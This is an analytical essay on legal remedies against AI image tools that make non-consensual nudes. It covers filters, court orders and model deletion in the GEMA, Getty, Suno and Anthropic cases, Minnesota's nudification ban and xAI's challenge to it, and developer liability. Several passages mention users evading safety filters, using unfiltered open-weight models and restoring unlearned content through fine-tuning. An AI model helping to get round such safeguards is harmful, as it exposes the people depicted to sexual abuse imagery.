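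The operator can block fewer legitimate uses by making the rule narrower. The surgeon and the painter don't need a real person's face, so a service could allow nudity in general while refusing to undress anyone in an uploaded photo. The cartoonist needs a real face, and an exception for public figures would permit the cartoon. But unless that exception excluded sexual images, it would also expose actors and politicians, who are frequent targets. The service could keep a consent list for performers who want sexual images of themselves.

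When one service refuses a request, the user can look for another with weaker safeguards. Harlan and colleagues cite research by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found that nudify apps in Apple's and Google's app stores had 483 million downloads in total. Users can also run an open-weight model with no operator to check their prompts, as people on 4chan evidently do.

Filters can still stop people who won't look for an alternative. Open-weight models and nudify apps were already available in December 2025, when Grok's public account was posting about 35,000 images a day. Over the next nine days, it averaged about 490,000 a day. Many of the people drawn in by the trend and Musk's encouragement had probably never sought out another tool, and a refusal might have stopped them.

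## Court orders against a model

An operator can loosen a filter as easily as add one, and a filter doesn't change the underlying model. Courts and regulators can also make orders about the model itself. Most of the cases so far concern lyrics, music, books, photographs and private data, not intimate images. Copyright owners can afford long lawsuits, and they have an original to compare with the output.

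### Five different orders

The possible orders differ in how much they leave behind.

| Order | What the defendant must do | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Withdraw the model from a market, or stop copying a work in it | The weights, wherever the order does not apply |
| Delete the model | Destroy the weights | Lawful training data, from which the company can train again |
| Retrain | Train a replacement without certain data | The ability to compose similar content |
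| Unlearn | Change the model so that certain content no longer appears | Information that further training may revive |
| Delete the dataset | Destroy files that the company obtained unlawfully | Any model it has already trained on them |

A company that must delete a model but may keep its lawful data will probably train a replacement, so it loses time and computing power but not necessarily the whole business. A company that must stop reproducing a song might retrain the model, try to make it unlearn the song, or buy a licence. No reported judgment seems to have ordered a developer to make a model unlearn a named person.

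Under copyright law, some of these orders depend on whether the model's weights are themselves a copy of a work. In the United States, a court can order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them.

### How much of a book a model can hold

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Because the researchers had the weights, they could read these probabilities directly instead of generating text over and over. They took passages of 100 tokens from each book, gave the model the first 50, and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to the 50 that really came next:

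P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If P is above 0.5, the model will reproduce those 50 tokens verbatim more than half the time. That requires a probability close to 1 at every step, since even 0.986 per token gives 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.49.

By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, while an earlier Llama model of similar size had memorised about 4%. The researchers later got Llama 3.1 70B to generate nearly the whole book from its opening words. But most of the models they tested had memorised little of most books. A court therefore has to decide whether a particular model contains a copy of a particular work, rather than whether AI models contain copies in general.

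### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, which manages music rights for composers, lyricists and publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The Munich Regional Court (Landgericht München I) ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. The judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerns GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, without letting it search the web. The answers mixed real lines with invented ones. For "36 Grad", the chatbot gave the 25-word chorus exactly and then made up a verse.

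OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked these answers. To show that a user could do so, it gave the chatbot 13 riddles, including six times six and the surname of a German goalkeeper. The combined answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this example helped GEMA, because GEMA's own questions had steered the chatbot far less. They also ruled out chance because of the length and complexity of the lyrics.

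LG München I then held that memorised lyrics are a copy in law. It was enough that the lyrics were fixed somewhere in the weights and that people could make them readable with a chatbot and a screen. EU law gives authors control over reproduction in any form, and the judges compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards much of a recording but still counts as a copy of the music. OpenAI objected that nobody could point to a separate set of data in the model that held a given song. The judges replied that some image files also scatter their information throughout the file.

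The EU's exception for text and data mining lets companies copy works to analyse them for patterns. The judges accepted that it can cover preparing training data, but held that it does not cover a work that stays in the model afterwards, because that copy serves no further analysis. If developers can't prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception doesn't cover training that causes it.

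The court issued two injunctions, each with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. One forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in its models, and the other forbids it to reproduce them or make them available in the chatbot's answers. OpenAI must also disclose its use of the lyrics and the resulting revenue, and pay damages. Filtering out every request for the lyrics might satisfy the second injunction, but it would leave in the models the copies that the first one forbids.

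The court did not order OpenAI to delete either model. German copyright law expressly lets defendants object that destroying copies would be disproportionate, but has no such provision for injunctions. OpenAI asked for six months to comply. The judges refused because GEMA had warned the company a year earlier and OpenAI had said that training a new model takes six months.

The judgment is not final. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) noted in August that it was under appeal, and HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the court stretched "reproduction" far beyond its intended meaning and undermined the data-mining exception. This objection has some force for a model that can produce only a line or two, but it is harder to apply to Llama 3.1 70B, from which people can recover nearly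 a whole novel.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

A week before the Munich ruling, on 4 November 2025, the High Court in London ruled differently in a case about Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had accused Stability AI of training the model on millions of Getty's pictures. During the trial, Getty dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question.

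Getty's remaining claim was about importing and distributing the model. British law forbids importing or dealing in an "infringing copy", which includes an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this definition because its developers had copied photographs to make it.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a downloadable file of weights could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy must still be a copy, and the claim failed because the weights had never stored the photographs, although training on them had changed the weights. She found some trade mark infringement because early versions of the model had sometimes generated pictures with Getty's or iStock's watermark. Getty obtained no order against the weights. In December 2025 the judge gave it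 permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

The two courts disagreed less than the results suggest. In London, Getty did not argue that the finished model contained its photographs, whereas GEMA had obtained recognisable lyrics from the model in its case. Stable Diffusion can also memorise pictures. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted about a hundred of its training images, most of which appeared many times in the data. An English claimant with similar evidence about its own photographs might do better than Getty did.

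### GEMA v Suno and the 176 attempts

GEMA's second case tested how much evidence of memorisation a court needs. Suno, an American company, runs a service that generates songs. On 31 July 2026, in LG München I (2026), the same Munich court held that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model contained the music of five well-known songs and the chorus of a sixth.

GEMA's staff and lawyers prompted Suno with each song's original lyrics, its title and a general style such as "Schlager" (German pop), but gave no instructions about melody or harmony. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan", and between 4 and 14 times for each of the other songs. Suno produces two recordings per prompt. For each song, GEMA gave the court the one recording it said was the clearest example.

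Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the result. The judges answered that repeating the same prompt doesn't change the model or its probabilities, so repetition does not steer the output. They added that lyrics influence where the stresses fall but don't determine a tune. The recording of "Atemlos" had the same key and tempo as the original and an almost identical chorus melody. On this evidence, the judges held that one recording per song was enough, and they refused Suno's request for an expert report on memorisation.

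Exact reproduction of a passage can be strong evidence that a model has learned the work, even if it happens rarely. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each token of a 50-token passage. It will produce the exact passage with probability 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about once in 194 attempts. A model that had learned nothing about the work and assigned each token a probability of 0.1 would need about 10⁵⁰ attempts.

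But the judges were looking for a recognisable tune, not an exact match, and GEMA had up to 352 recordings of one song to choose from. Picking the closest of many makes an accidental resemblance more likely. Entering the same prompts into a music model trained without these songs would have been a useful control. Coincidence still seems very unlikely for "Atemlos", because the verse, chorus and interlude all resembled the original. Coincidence would be a greater concern in a case about a few bars.

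GEMA lost its "making available" argument because of the number of attempts. In German law, the term means that people can get a work at a time of their choosing. LG München I held that someone who may need 176 identical prompts cannot do that. Suno's free accounts allowed ten recordings a day, which is five prompts, so 176 prompts would have taken more than a month. GEMA said it had obtained other infringing recordings of the songs but had not submitted them. GEMA won instead under the broader right to communicate a work to the public.

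The court forbade Suno to store the songs in its model in Germany, to offer them there through the model, and to reproduce altered versions of them as outputs. It also forbade the company to copy them for training in the United States. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports that the judges applied American law to the training and decided that it was not fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses. GEMA would probably need help from American courts to enforce the ban on copying for training.

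| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty v Stability AI | GEMA v Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Photographs | Five songs and one chorus |
| Are the weights a copy? | Yes, of these lyrics | No | Yes, of this music |
| Order about the model | Stop reproducing the lyrics in it | None | Stop storing the music in it in Germany, and stop training on it |
| Appeal | Pending in Munich | Permission granted | Not confirmed by August 2026 |

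Neither Munich judgment required the destruction of a model, and GEMA seems to want payment more than deletion. Its statement on the Suno case, *Court rules in favour of music creators*, stresses that AI companies need licences and must pay creators. Licensing deals can also take models out of use. According to *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?*, record companies that have negotiated with Suno and its competitor Udio expect new models trained on licensed music to replace the old ones.

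### Orders a company can follow

An injunction must also specify what the defendant has to avoid. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, for training on their lyrics. In early 2025 the two sides agreed that Anthropic would keep its filters against reproducing lyrics. The publishers also wanted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues, to stop Anthropic from training future models on their lyrics.

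In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee of the federal court in northern California refused to grant music publishers an injunction against Anthropic. The lawsuit listed about 500 songs, but the publishers wanted the injunction to cover their whole catalogues, which held hundreds of thousands of songs and kept growing. Anthropic would have had no reliable way to tell whether a particular text in its training data fell under the order. The judge also found that the publishers had not shown harm that money could not repair later.

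GEMA avoided the first problem by attaching the text or music of each work to its claim. A victim of NCII could similarly supply a list of photographs, but the list would not cover pictures nobody has generated yet. An order never to train on "any image of her" would be broader but harder to follow, since a developer would have to run face recognition on billions of pictures to find her.

### Destroying the files but keeping the model

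The settlement in *Bartz v Anthropic* applies to a dataset. Authors had sued Anthropic for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training on books without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. The judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement does not require Anthropic to destroy or retrain any model.

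That result follows from the judge's finding that possessing the files was unlawful, since destroying them ends the possession. But destroying a dataset doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it, so any passages the model has memorised remain. The settlement partly addresses this, because authors kept their claims over infringing outputs.

### Model deletion at the FTC

US regulators have gone further in privacy cases. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces model deletion to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The FTC's January 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever, made the remedy better known.

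The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and used millions of faces from those photos to develop technology it sold to businesses. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the face templates it had made without consent, and the models it had developed with users' photos. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, described this as making the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

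Other settlements included similar terms. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that its app Kurbo had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, Edmodo, an education company, and Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, accepted similar requirements. That December, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete pictures from its face-recognition system and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

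Because the companies settled, no judge had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed these terms against their will. Wilf-Townsend notes that no statute specifically provides for model deletion and that no court had ruled on it by 2025. Roberts (2026) writes in *Disgorgement & Destruction* that the US Supreme Court has not addressed such a remedy either.

### Whether deletion is out of proportion

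The FTC's orders to destroy models typically cover any model that came "in whole or in part" from unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. Under this rule, a company would have to destroy a model trained on a billion lawful files and one unlawful file, even if that file had added nothing to the model's value and caused no harm. The FTC has so far used the remedy where it was plausibly reasonable, but private claimants may be less restrained. Someone with a small claim could threaten a company's most valuable product and demand a large settlement.

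Supporters of deletion often compare it to disgorgement, a remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their unjust gains. Wilf-Townsend objects that disgorgement is limited to gains the wrong caused, and proposes that courts deciding whether to order a model deleted consider how culpable the defendant was, including what it knew; how ordering or refusing deletion would affect the claimant, the defendant and other people; and whether a narrower remedy would work.

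Roberts describes a pending case that would test such limits. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wants the court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models, among other remedies. OpenAI argues that its training is fair use. If the newspaper wins, the court will have to decide what to do with a model whose training was partly lawful and partly unlawful.

The case for deleting a model rests mainly on deterrence. A model remains useful after its training data is deleted, so an order that covers only the data may let the company keep most of what it gained. Fines may not deter companies that treat them as a business expense. A hypothetical example shows the strength and limit of this argument. Suppose a company can add $1 million to the value of a $500 million model by using unlawful data, and has a one in ten chance of being caught.

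| Penalty if caught | Expected cost of cheating |
|---|---|
| Pay back the $1 million gain | $0.1 million |
| Pay $15 million | $1.5 million |
| Lose the $500 million model | $50 million |

Making the company pay back its gain wouldn't deter cheating, because cheating would still bring in ten times what it costs on average. Deleting the model would deter it, but would cost the company $500 million, which is 500 times the gain. A penalty of $15 million would be enough. On these figures, deletion is excessive unless the company can't or won't pay, or the model itself causes harm that a payment wouldn't stop. Deletion is easier to defend if the company can retrain on its lawful data, because the loss is then smaller.

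### The European data protection view

EU data protection law is better suited than copyright to protecting people who appear in photographs, because a photograph of someone is usually her personal data, whoever took it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. It says regulators can respond to unlawful training with a fine, a temporary restriction, or an order to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, they can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate.

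The Board also said that a company may lawfully use a model that was trained unlawfully if the model is anonymous by the time the company uses it. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, either from the weights or through prompts, is insignificant. If the model still contains personal data, regulators have to judge each case separately. A company that deploys a model developed by another company is also expected to check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

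The claim that later fixes can't cure unlawful training is right about the past, since a company remains liable for copying or using data unlawfully even if it changes the model afterwards. In the Suno case, GEMA argued that the company's new safeguards dealt only with outputs and left the memorised music in the model. Suno told the court in April 2026 that it no longer kept weights on German servers. The judges disregarded this statement because it came too late, and added that it would not have been enough without a binding promise backed by penalties.

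The claim goes too far as a statement about future use. The Board accepts that anonymisation can make later use lawful, and Getty dropped its claim about outputs once Stability had blocked the prompts. But a company that relies on unlearning has to show that the data is gone from the weights, which is difficult in practice because further training has brought back many subjects that seemed to have disappeared.

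### What an order can reach

Even an order to destroy a model binds only the defendant and those acting for it. If a court ordered Meta to destroy Llama 3.1 70B, people who had downloaded the model could still extract Harry Potter from their copies. The Rite Aid settlement required the company to tell others to delete their copies, but such a requirement works only if the company knows who has them.

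The Munich court's reasoning could help rights holders act against publicly available copies of a model. If weights that contain a song are a copy of it, anyone who stores them on a server in Germany is copying the song. GEMA could in principle demand that a site that hosts models remove such a file, without first suing the developer. The court did not have to consider this, because GEMA was suing companies that ran their own services. A rights holder in England would have no such argument against a model like the one in the Getty case.

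The copyright argument mostly fails for intimate images, because a nude composed by a model has no original photograph for the weights to contain. Data protection law may still apply if the model learned a woman's face from photographs of her. But an order removing those photographs from one model would not affect another company's model trained on similar pictures from the internet, or stop anyone from uploading a photo of her.

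Deletion makes more sense for an adapter. Suppose a former partner trains one on 20 private photographs of Mara Lindqvist, the fictional actor, to make nudes of her. He knows what he is doing, nobody else has a legitimate use for the file, and no narrower remedy would protect her as well. All three of Wilf-Townsend's considerations support destroying it. If the same 20 photographs were among two billion pictures used to train a base model, they would make up 0.000001% of the data, and destroying that model would affect everyone who uses it. If the former partner had kept the photographs, he could still train another adapter on a different base model, so the order would need to cover the photographs too.

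## Laws and injunctions against a capability

A capability order is a law or injunction that forbids offering a tool able to produce a stated kind of output. It still applies after the company retrains its model, licenses a different one or adds an adapter, whereas a company that only has to destroy one model can usually offer another that makes the same pictures. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the weights contain a copy of anything. The order is also less likely than model deletion to be disproportionate, because the company can keep a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars as long as users can't get the forbidden output from it.

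However, an order never to produce a certain kind of picture is harder to define and check than an order to destroy a particular file, because it also covers requests that nobody has thought of yet.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The clearest example is Minnesota's House File 1606, which bans nudification technology. The two chambers passed it by a combined vote of 197 to 1, Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology* calls it the first outright state ban on the technology, after Texas and California had passed laws aimed at operators of nudification tools.

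The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image or video to depict an intimate part that an original image of an identifiable person did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that person. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not let users access, download or use it to nudify images or videos, and must not nudify them on users' behalf. The law also bans advertising such a service.

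The term "intimate part" comes from an older Minnesota statute and includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*. Minnesota's nudification law therefore probably covers a realistic picture that puts a clothed woman in a bikini, but the federal Take It Down Act probably doesn't.

The ban does not apply if a tool requires the user's "technical skill", meaning substantial use of individual skill and judgment in directing, shaping or controlling the output. Painting a nude by hand in Photoshop takes that kind of skill, but typing "take her clothes off" does not. Open-weight models are harder to classify. Installing one may take some expertise, but installation doesn't shape the picture, and afterwards the user may only have to type a sentence. A court could reasonably decide that the exemption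 doesn't cover them.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The wording refers to people using the tool, so a picture that a million people see could still be one violation. Gizmodo instead counts each time someone accesses a deepfake, which would make the penalties for a viral picture ruinous. The person shown can also sue for an injunction, punitive damages, legal fees and up to three times their actual damages.

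Even with the narrower count, the possible penalties grow quickly. Suppose people in Minnesota make 100,000 edits a day with one service, 1% of them are attempts to nudify someone, and the filter stops 98% of those attempts:

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 20 violations a day

20 × $500,000 = $10 million a day

These usage figures are invented, and a court could impose much less than the maximum. But a filter 200 times better would still allow one violation every ten days. HF 1606 sets no acceptable error rate and doesn't excuse a company that took reasonable precautions.

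The definition fits best when a user uploads a picture, because that picture is the original. It also seems to cover an adapter that puts a woman's face on a generated nude body. It is less clear whether the definition covers an image generated from only an actor's name, since there may be no identifiable "original" for comparison. If a model has memorised a real nude photograph and reproduces it, the ban may not apply, because the original already showed the intimate parts.

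### The case of xAI v. Ellison

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, arguing that HF 1606 violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Two days later the company asked the federal court in Minnesota to stop the state from enforcing the law against it before 1 August. On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank explained in an *Order* (2026) that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited almost three months after the law was signed. The judge refused a temporary restraining order and scheduled a fuller hearing.

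On 4 September Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, again relying on the delay and finding that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later repair. Frank added that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Ticong reports that xAI had also weakened its request by restricting Grok for users in the state.

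Judge Frank did not decide whether the law is constitutional. He called the issues complex and expected to address them soon when ruling on the state's motion to dismiss. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the September ruling did not discuss xAI's chances of winning. xAI appealed the same day.

On 2 October the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction for the duration of its appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), citing CBS Minnesota, reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

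The appeals court had seemed less sympathetic to late challenges earlier in the year. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) describes a February ruling that let Minnesota keep enforcing a separate law against election deepfakes, after a state legislator had waited 16 months to seek an injunction. xAI waited much less time and faced large possible penalties, which may explain the different result. The judges may also have found xAI's constitutional argument serious, since courts normally consider the chance of success before granting an injunction during an appeal. They gave no reasons, so the order is weak evidence of what they will decide.

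The order's scope is also uncertain. *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (Reuters, carried by MPR News, 2026) describes the law as on hold. But xAI had originally asked Frank to stop enforcement only against xAI, and Ellison is the only defendant. An injunction against Ellison would not obviously prevent victims from filing their own lawsuits, or protect an unrelated nudify app.

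By early December, neither court appeared to have ruled on whether the ban is constitutional. Court challenges to related laws have had mixed results. Fortune (2026) reports that a court blocked California's election deepfake law on free speech grounds, while Minnesota's had so far survived.

### Is the ban too broad?

A law can be unconstitutionally overbroad if it restricts too much lawful speech, even when the legislature could ban much of what it covers. A company that challenges a whole law as overbroad must show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional, compared with its legitimate ones.

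xAI accepts that Minnesota may act against the spread of fake nudes made without consent. It objects that HF 1606 also covers harmless swimwear, shirtless men, and nude images that the person shown has agreed to. There is no exception for politics, art, medicine or journalism. xAI's examples include a picture of two politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. The company also argues that providers would be liable for what users make even when they forbid nudification and try to prevent it.

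The state's main reply is that it is regulating a tool. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) compares the ban to laws against software that breaks the copy protection on DVDs. Courts have treated those laws as regulating what the software does, even though it is written in code and people may use it to make lawful copies.

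The distinction affects how strictly judges examine the law. If HF 1606 regulates the function of a tool, Minnesota must show that the law serves a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. If it restricts speech because of its content, the state must normally show that no less restrictive method would work as well. Although HF 1606 regulates tools, determining whether a tool is illegal requires looking at the pictures it makes, which gives xAI a reasonable argument for the stricter test.

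The state also argues that xAI cannot speak for its users. Because the company prohibits nudification and has sued a user over it, the state says, its interests conflict with those of anyone who wants to make such pictures. This argument is persuasive for abusive users. But a company that fears a $500,000 penalty will probably also block doubtful requests it would otherwise have allowed, and in those cases its interests match those of the users it refuses.

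The state argues that HF 1606's realism requirement exempts parody because nobody could reasonably take parody for fact. This argument seems too hasty, because the law concerns whether the body part is believable, not whether the scene is. Viewers may know that Pritzker never entered a sumo ring and still believe that the photorealistic chest in the picture is his. A judge could solve the problem by reading the law more narrowly, and the state suggests asking the Minnesota Supreme Court to interpret "intimate part" if necessary.

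The state says people can get the same result another way for consensual pictures and other lawful uses. A woman who wants a nude photo of herself can take one, and a satirist can use Photoshop. The argument is fairly strong for an ordinary selfie, but weaker for a patient who wants a realistic preview of a breast reconstruction, or for someone who can't afford an artist. An exception for documented consent would protect both without helping abusers much, although companies would have to check that the consent was genuine.

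The parties also disagree about when the harm occurs. xAI distinguishes making a picture from spreading it, and argues that existing laws on deepfakes and removal are less restrictive alternatives. Minnesota's lawyers answer that making the picture already violates the dignity and privacy of the person depicted, because the user who requested it sees it immediately. They add that removal depends on someone finding the picture, and that more than half of victims don't know who targeted them.

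Much of the case for capability orders depends on whether creating the images is harmful in itself. If only sharing causes serious harm, a state could concentrate on platforms and the people who post, but if creation is also harmful, removal always comes too late. Even someone who rejects the state's view of dignity might support some control at creation, because a harasser can post the picture or show it to the victim at any time. In testimony to Minnesota legislators, Jessica Guistolise said a man she had trusted for over 20 years made fake pornography of her and more than 80 other women, using a family photo from her private Facebook account. She said she still looks around restaurants and wonders who knows about the images.

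The outcome of the overbreadth argument may depend partly on how many lawful images the ban would affect, which nobody knows. The state points to xAI's more than 70,000 reports of suspected child abuse material and says the company gave no comparable figures for lawful images. But those reports don't show how many adult images were consensual, satirical or medical. A judge could more easily uphold the ban for an app that advertises "Undress Any Girl You Want", a slogan quoted in the legislative record, than for a general image editor.

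### How other laws define a forbidden tool

The European Union has chosen a rule that leaves more room for imperfect safeguards. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed to amend the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to ban systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban would cover systems designed for this purpose, systems that companies market without reasonable measures to prevent it, and people who use a system to make such material. The agreed compliance date was 2 December 2026, too recent for regulators to have shown how they will apply the ban.

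Under the agreed wording, a company could defend itself by showing that its precautions were reasonable, and a performer's consent would matter. A service that let through one picture in a million would probably face less legal risk in Europe than under HF 1606. But "reasonable" gives companies less certainty, because a safeguard that is adequate in January may no longer be by June if users have published a way around it.

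British legislation defines prohibited tools more by their purpose. The government's Crime and Policing legislation, introduced in 2025, includes an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a child sexual abuse image-generator. The definition covers programs and electronic files made or adapted to create such images, so a model adapter can qualify. A general image model does not qualify merely because someone could misuse it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In December 2025, the government announced that it would also ban the creation and supply of nudification tools.

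Unlike Minnesota's ban, the possession offence covers a person who keeps an abusive tool without offering it to anyone. Criminalising possession is easier to justify for child abuse material, which has no lawful consensual version. A similar offence for adult nudity would have to distinguish a harasser's adapter from one that a performer had made of herself.

The NO FAKES bill, which members of the US Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone a right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness, including non-sexual ones. It would make people liable for publishing unauthorised replicas, or for offering a product or service designed primarily to make them of a specifically identified individual. That includes an adapter that generates one actor's face, or a voice model trained to imitate one singer. It probably doesn't include a nudify app that works on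 any uploaded photo, because the app isn't designed for a particular person. Unlike HF 1606, the bill has exceptions for news, documentary, commentary and satire.

### Claims against developers

A legislature may not need to ban a capability if victims can make its developer pay for the harm. Proposals for manufacturer liability would treat AI models like other products, whose makers may owe compensation when a defective design injures someone. Minnesota's memorandum cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida accepted that a chatbot app could be a product for such a claim.

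Several people have sued xAI over Grok. Five children brought a class action alleging that users turned their photographs into abuse material, two Arkansas families sued over images of their daughters, and a British Labour MP sued over fakes of herself. According to the state's memorandum, SpaceX, which owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. Losses of that size give a company reason to improve its filters even if no regulator acts.

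In a typical design claim, the plaintiff argues that the company could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. A plaintiff suing xAI could point to competing services that refused nearly the same prompts in January 2026, and to xAI's own statement that it can selectively disable nudification. xAI would answer that users deliberately evaded its safeguards.

Plaintiffs in one case have added Stability AI to their suit against xAI. A claim against an open-weight developer is harder to prove because Stability doesn't see what people do with downloaded copies, and someone else may have fine-tuned the model, removed its filter or put it behind an app. The plaintiff would have to identify the model that made the picture and show that its release, rather than later changes, caused her injury. The developer could respond that filtering the training data would not have prevented the abuse, since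 models can compose nudity from the remaining data and users can add the capability back.

Minnesota's lawyers also rely on *MGM v. Grokster*, a 2005 Supreme Court case about file-sharing software. The justices recognised that when too many people infringe copyright to sue them all, suing the distributor may be the only practical option. That reasoning fits a nudify app with millions of anonymous users. But the Court held the distributors liable because they had promoted infringement, not simply because their software made it possible. The precedent therefore supports claims against companies that advertise their apps' ability to undress people in images more strongly than claims against everyone who releases an image model that can do so.

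Liability makes a developer pay for harm but lets it decide how to avoid that harm, whereas a capability order makes the result unlawful even if the developer would rather pay. Compensation afterwards may not satisfy a victim who wants the pictures to stop. But under liability, a developer can keep a useful feature if the remaining risk is small.

### Three orders for one victim

Suppose Mara Lindqvist, the fictional actor, sues a company whose hosted image editor has produced fake nudes of her. She could ask for three different kinds of order.

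An order against outputs would require the company to delete the listed pictures and any identical copies from its site, and to delete any other fake nude of her within 48 hours of learning about it. An order against a model would require the company to destroy the weights of the model that made the pictures, any adapters trained on her photographs, and those photographs. A capability order would forbid the company from offering any tool that produces a realistic nude picture of her without her documented consent, whichever model the tool uses.

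| Situation | Order against outputs | Order against the model | Capability order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised picture | Deletes copies that someone finds | Destroys this model's version | Blocks it, if the wording includes real nude photos |
| Likeness composed by the model | Deletes pictures that someone finds | Works until a replacement can compose her | Blocks it |
| User uploads her photo | Deletes pictures that someone finds | Works until the company offers another editor | Blocks it |
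| User adds an adapter | Deletes pictures that someone finds | Destroys adapters the company holds | Blocks it on the company's service |
| Open-weight developer | Has little effect if it hosts no pictures | Ends its own distribution of the model | Restricts what it may release next |
| Foreign site | Needs cooperation abroad or from intermediaries | Same, and destruction is hard to verify | Same, though a country can block access |
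| Private user | Can require deletion if she identifies him | Can require him to destroy his copy | Doesn't apply if he offers the tool to nobody |

"Blocks it" applies only if the company complies. Against a hosted service, the capability order is the most useful of the three because it covers every route to the content and still applies if the company changes the model. The output order still matters because pictures already online stay there after the editor stops making new ones.

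The advantage mostly disappears with open-weight models. If the developer were the defendant, a court could forbid it to release another model that makes such pictures. The developer might make the model unlearn Lindqvist's face and nudity before release, but a user could restore both with fine-tuning. A court would have to decide whether the order covers only the model as released or also what someone can add later. Covering later additions might prevent the developer from releasing any capable image model, while excluding them would let it comply even if users could produce the forbidden pictures after an evening of fine-tuning. In either case, the order would not affect copies people already have.

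The effect of an order against a foreign site depends more on who will enforce it than on its wording. HF 1606 allows a Minnesota resident to sue in the state's courts even if the defendant lives elsewhere, but it doesn't give a Minnesota judge control over a server in another country. Lindqvist would probably have to seek help from app stores, payment firms or search engines, or persuade a court where the operator lives to act.

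If a woman's former partner uses an open-weight model at home to make sexual images of her, she needs an order aimed at his conduct. It could forbid him to make such images with any tool and require him to delete the pictures, adapter and source photographs. This is close to a capability order because it prohibits a result, but it binds the user of a tool instead of its provider. A court would struggle to detect a violation unless he shared a picture or someone lawfully searched his computer.

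### What a clear order has to specify

The refusal of the music publishers' injunction against Anthropic shows that an order must be precise enough for a company to know what would violate it. An order never to "enable abuse of Mara Lindqvist" would fail for the same reason. A workable version must settle at least five points.

| Point | Possible wording for Lindqvist's case |
|---|---|
| Defendant | The company, its successors, and anyone who runs the editor for it |
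| Forbidden result | A realistic image or video of her showing specified body parts |
| Test | 10,000 attempts by an independent tester, repeated after each model change |
| Tolerated error rate | No more than ten forbidden pictures in the 10,000 attempts |
| Exceptions | Pictures she has approved in writing, and other uses the court lists |

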